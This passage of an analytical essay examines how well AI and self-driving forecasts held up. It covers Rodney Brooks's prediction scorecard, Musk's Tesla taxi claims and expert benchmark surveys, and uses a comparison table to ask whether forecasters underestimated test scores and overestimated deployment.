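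Most of the scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It described the agents of 2025 as impressive in cherry-picked examples but unreliable in practice, which is a fair account of that year. But it put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group now thinks the lead was two months at most.

### Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's scorecard

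Driverless cars are the best-known case of overly optimistic forecasts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with fifty years in AI, keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had reached their target dates and none had come true.

Elon Musk was still making such predictions in 2025. That October he said that Tesla's taxi service in Austin, which began with 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. In November he said the company would double the fleet, to 60. He had also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, but it reached none of them. In Austin, Tesla still put a safety monitor in the cars that carried paying customers.

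Brooks published his own predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year and some "by" a certain year, and marked a few as not happening before 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

In mid-2026 Brooks scored seven more of his 2018 predictions before they were due, six of them in his own favour. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he argues, for example, that nobody will have a robot by 2028 that can help an elderly person with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, because nobody has a convincing demonstration of even one. Drawing this conclusion from a missing demonstration is reasonable, because companies have every reason to show a success if they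 have one, and a product usually takes years to follow.

He also ruled out driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and didn't believe it could then expand fivefold in a year. By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas, some of which include several of those 100 cities. His forecast will probably still hold, but it is less safe than it looked in the summer. His one miss was a "by" forecast that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which he admits was too optimistic.

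A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If Brooks says "no earlier than 2028" and the robot arrives in 2045, his forecast counts as correct. His record is therefore good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but it doesn't show that he can predict when things will happen.

Some of his scoring is also generous. He had predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, but he didn't count his prediction as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and passengers have less choice of where to stop than in an ordinary taxi. Passengers might reasonably count it as wrong.

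He had also forecast that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. But deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and he explains in the same post that language models are built on such networks.

### Forecasts and opinions from autumn 2025

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made two forecasts whose target dates have passed or are close. The first was that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026.

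Schrittwieser's forecast came true if succeeding half the time is enough. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Even Mythos Preview could handle only about three hours' work at an 80% success rate, and an employer would probably expect an assistant who works full days to succeed more often than that. In figures published after Schrittwieser's deadline, OpenAI's agents were still completing only about a third of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

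Schrittwieser's second forecast was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which compares models with human professionals, was already at 87% in March. Results were less impressive in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), for which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of AI work judged at least barely good enough rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% by this standard by 2030 if the trend continues. The data don't cover the models of 2026, so they don't refute Schrittwieser's forecast, but they make it doubtful that a high GDPval score means a model can do an expert's job.

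In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Patel that artificial general intelligence was a decade away, and in the same month he called AI agents "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Anyone who quoted the "slop" remark in the new year to show that coding agents were useless was relying on an opinion he had already given up. His change of mind about the tools he was already using doesn't refute his ten-year forecast, which has nine years to run.

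Long-range forecasts also changed. The AI Futures Project pushed back its expected dates during 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to affect society slightly more by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, but their median date for general intelligence was still 2050. The institute defines general intelligence strictly, as outperforming a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation.

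### Whether the errors form a pattern

A common summary of this record is that forecasts have been too low for test scores and too high for deployment, meaning the use of AI in the world. Patel similarly says that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. In the table, "too high" means that the forecaster expected more than happened, or expected it sooner.

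| Kind | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Contest forecasters, 2021 | 52% on MATH by 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 | Too low |
| Test | AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | 1.1 on RE-Bench | 1.13 | About right |
| Test | Same survey | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | About right |
| Test | Same survey | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too low |
| Test | Same survey | 60% on OSWorld | 72.6% | Too low |
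| Test | Same survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too high |
| Test | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Test | Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 33% | Too low |
| Test | Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon (50%) by end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Too low |
| Test | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 3.4-hour horizon (80%) by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
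| Use | Executives, by 2017 | 18 self-driving predictions due by 2025 | None fulfilled, by Brooks's count | Too high |
| Use | Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin by end of 2025 | Plan cut to about 60 | Too high |
| Use | AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | 2% of Americans name technology as top problem | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Use | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | October 2025 | Too high |
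| Use | AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | $16 billion revenue for three companies | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Use | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $18 billion revenue for leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| Use | Brooks, 2018 | No taxi service with free choice of stops before 2032 | Waymo offers something close | Too low, though he disputes it |

Eight of the ten forecasts about tests were clearly off, and six of those were too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least six of the eight would be too low about 14% of the time. Of the seven forecasts about use, four were too high and three too low, so they show no pattern. The row for the executives covers eighteen failures, but all were about the same technology and probably shared the same mistake.

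The table also mixes different kinds of forecaster. Most of the test forecasts come from panels and surveys, while the worst forecasts about use come from executives whose companies were selling cars. Comparing forecasts by the same people removes that difference, and the pattern doesn't hold in either of two such comparisons. The survey participants were roughly right on average about tests, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. *AI 2027* was too high on its one benchmark and slightly low on revenue.

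Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 fit it somewhat better. She chose ten tasks and gave five of them about an 80% chance of being done that year and the other five about 20%. If her probabilities were right, about five would be done by December. By mid-August, *Hurtling through 2026* counts two as clearly done (getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finishing a Pokémon game) and two more as arguably done. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and somewhat ahead in games. It was only roughly on track in logistics, where nobody had documented an agent organising a child's birthday party by itself, and organising a wedding was still far off.

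The starting score may explain the forecasting errors better. Forecasters guessed too low on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models began at around 7%, and on Cybench and OSWorld, where they began at 35% and 24.5%. They guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified, where models already scored about 72%. Scores can stay low for a while and then rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-2, and the last few points can come slowly. But it's easy to find a pattern like this after seeing the results, and FrontierMath, which also started low, doesn't fit it.

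"Deployment" covers things that spread at very different speeds. A company can sell a chatbot to millions of people who already own a computer, so revenue can grow almost fivefold in a year, as it did in 2025. A taxi company has to buy cars, open depots and get permission to operate. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make badly wrong predictions when they confuse the speed of one stage of a technology's development with that of another. That explains the self-driving forecasts well, but forecasters underestimated revenue.

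### Why remembered forecasts mislead

The table is also a selected sample, because people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. Kokotajlo is known partly for a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected, and the US restricted chip exports about a year and a half earlier than he expected. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

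It is an impressive record, but many other people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and few readers go back to the posts that were wrong. If 200 people each made ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of them got nine or more right. Kokotajlo's forecasts were much more specific than coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain all of his success. Even so, *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill, because people were already watching when he published it. A pace of 65% is a respectable result, though less impressive than the reputation that drew readers to it would suggest.

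Collections of bold claims have the opposite bias. They probably make optimists seem wrong more often than they are, because people who expect a fairly ordinary year are less quotable. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which it judges mostly false. It also includes a forecast giving a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. None of the models did so.

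Surveys reduce this problem by fixing their questions in advance and reporting every answer, but researchers still choose the questions, and they like to ask about tests that models mostly fail because those leave the most room for progress. A forecast of 14% on such a test can be 86 points too low but only 14 points too high. A survey made up mostly of these tests is likely to find that experts underestimate AI, even if the same experts would overestimate how quickly models will master tests they nearly pass.
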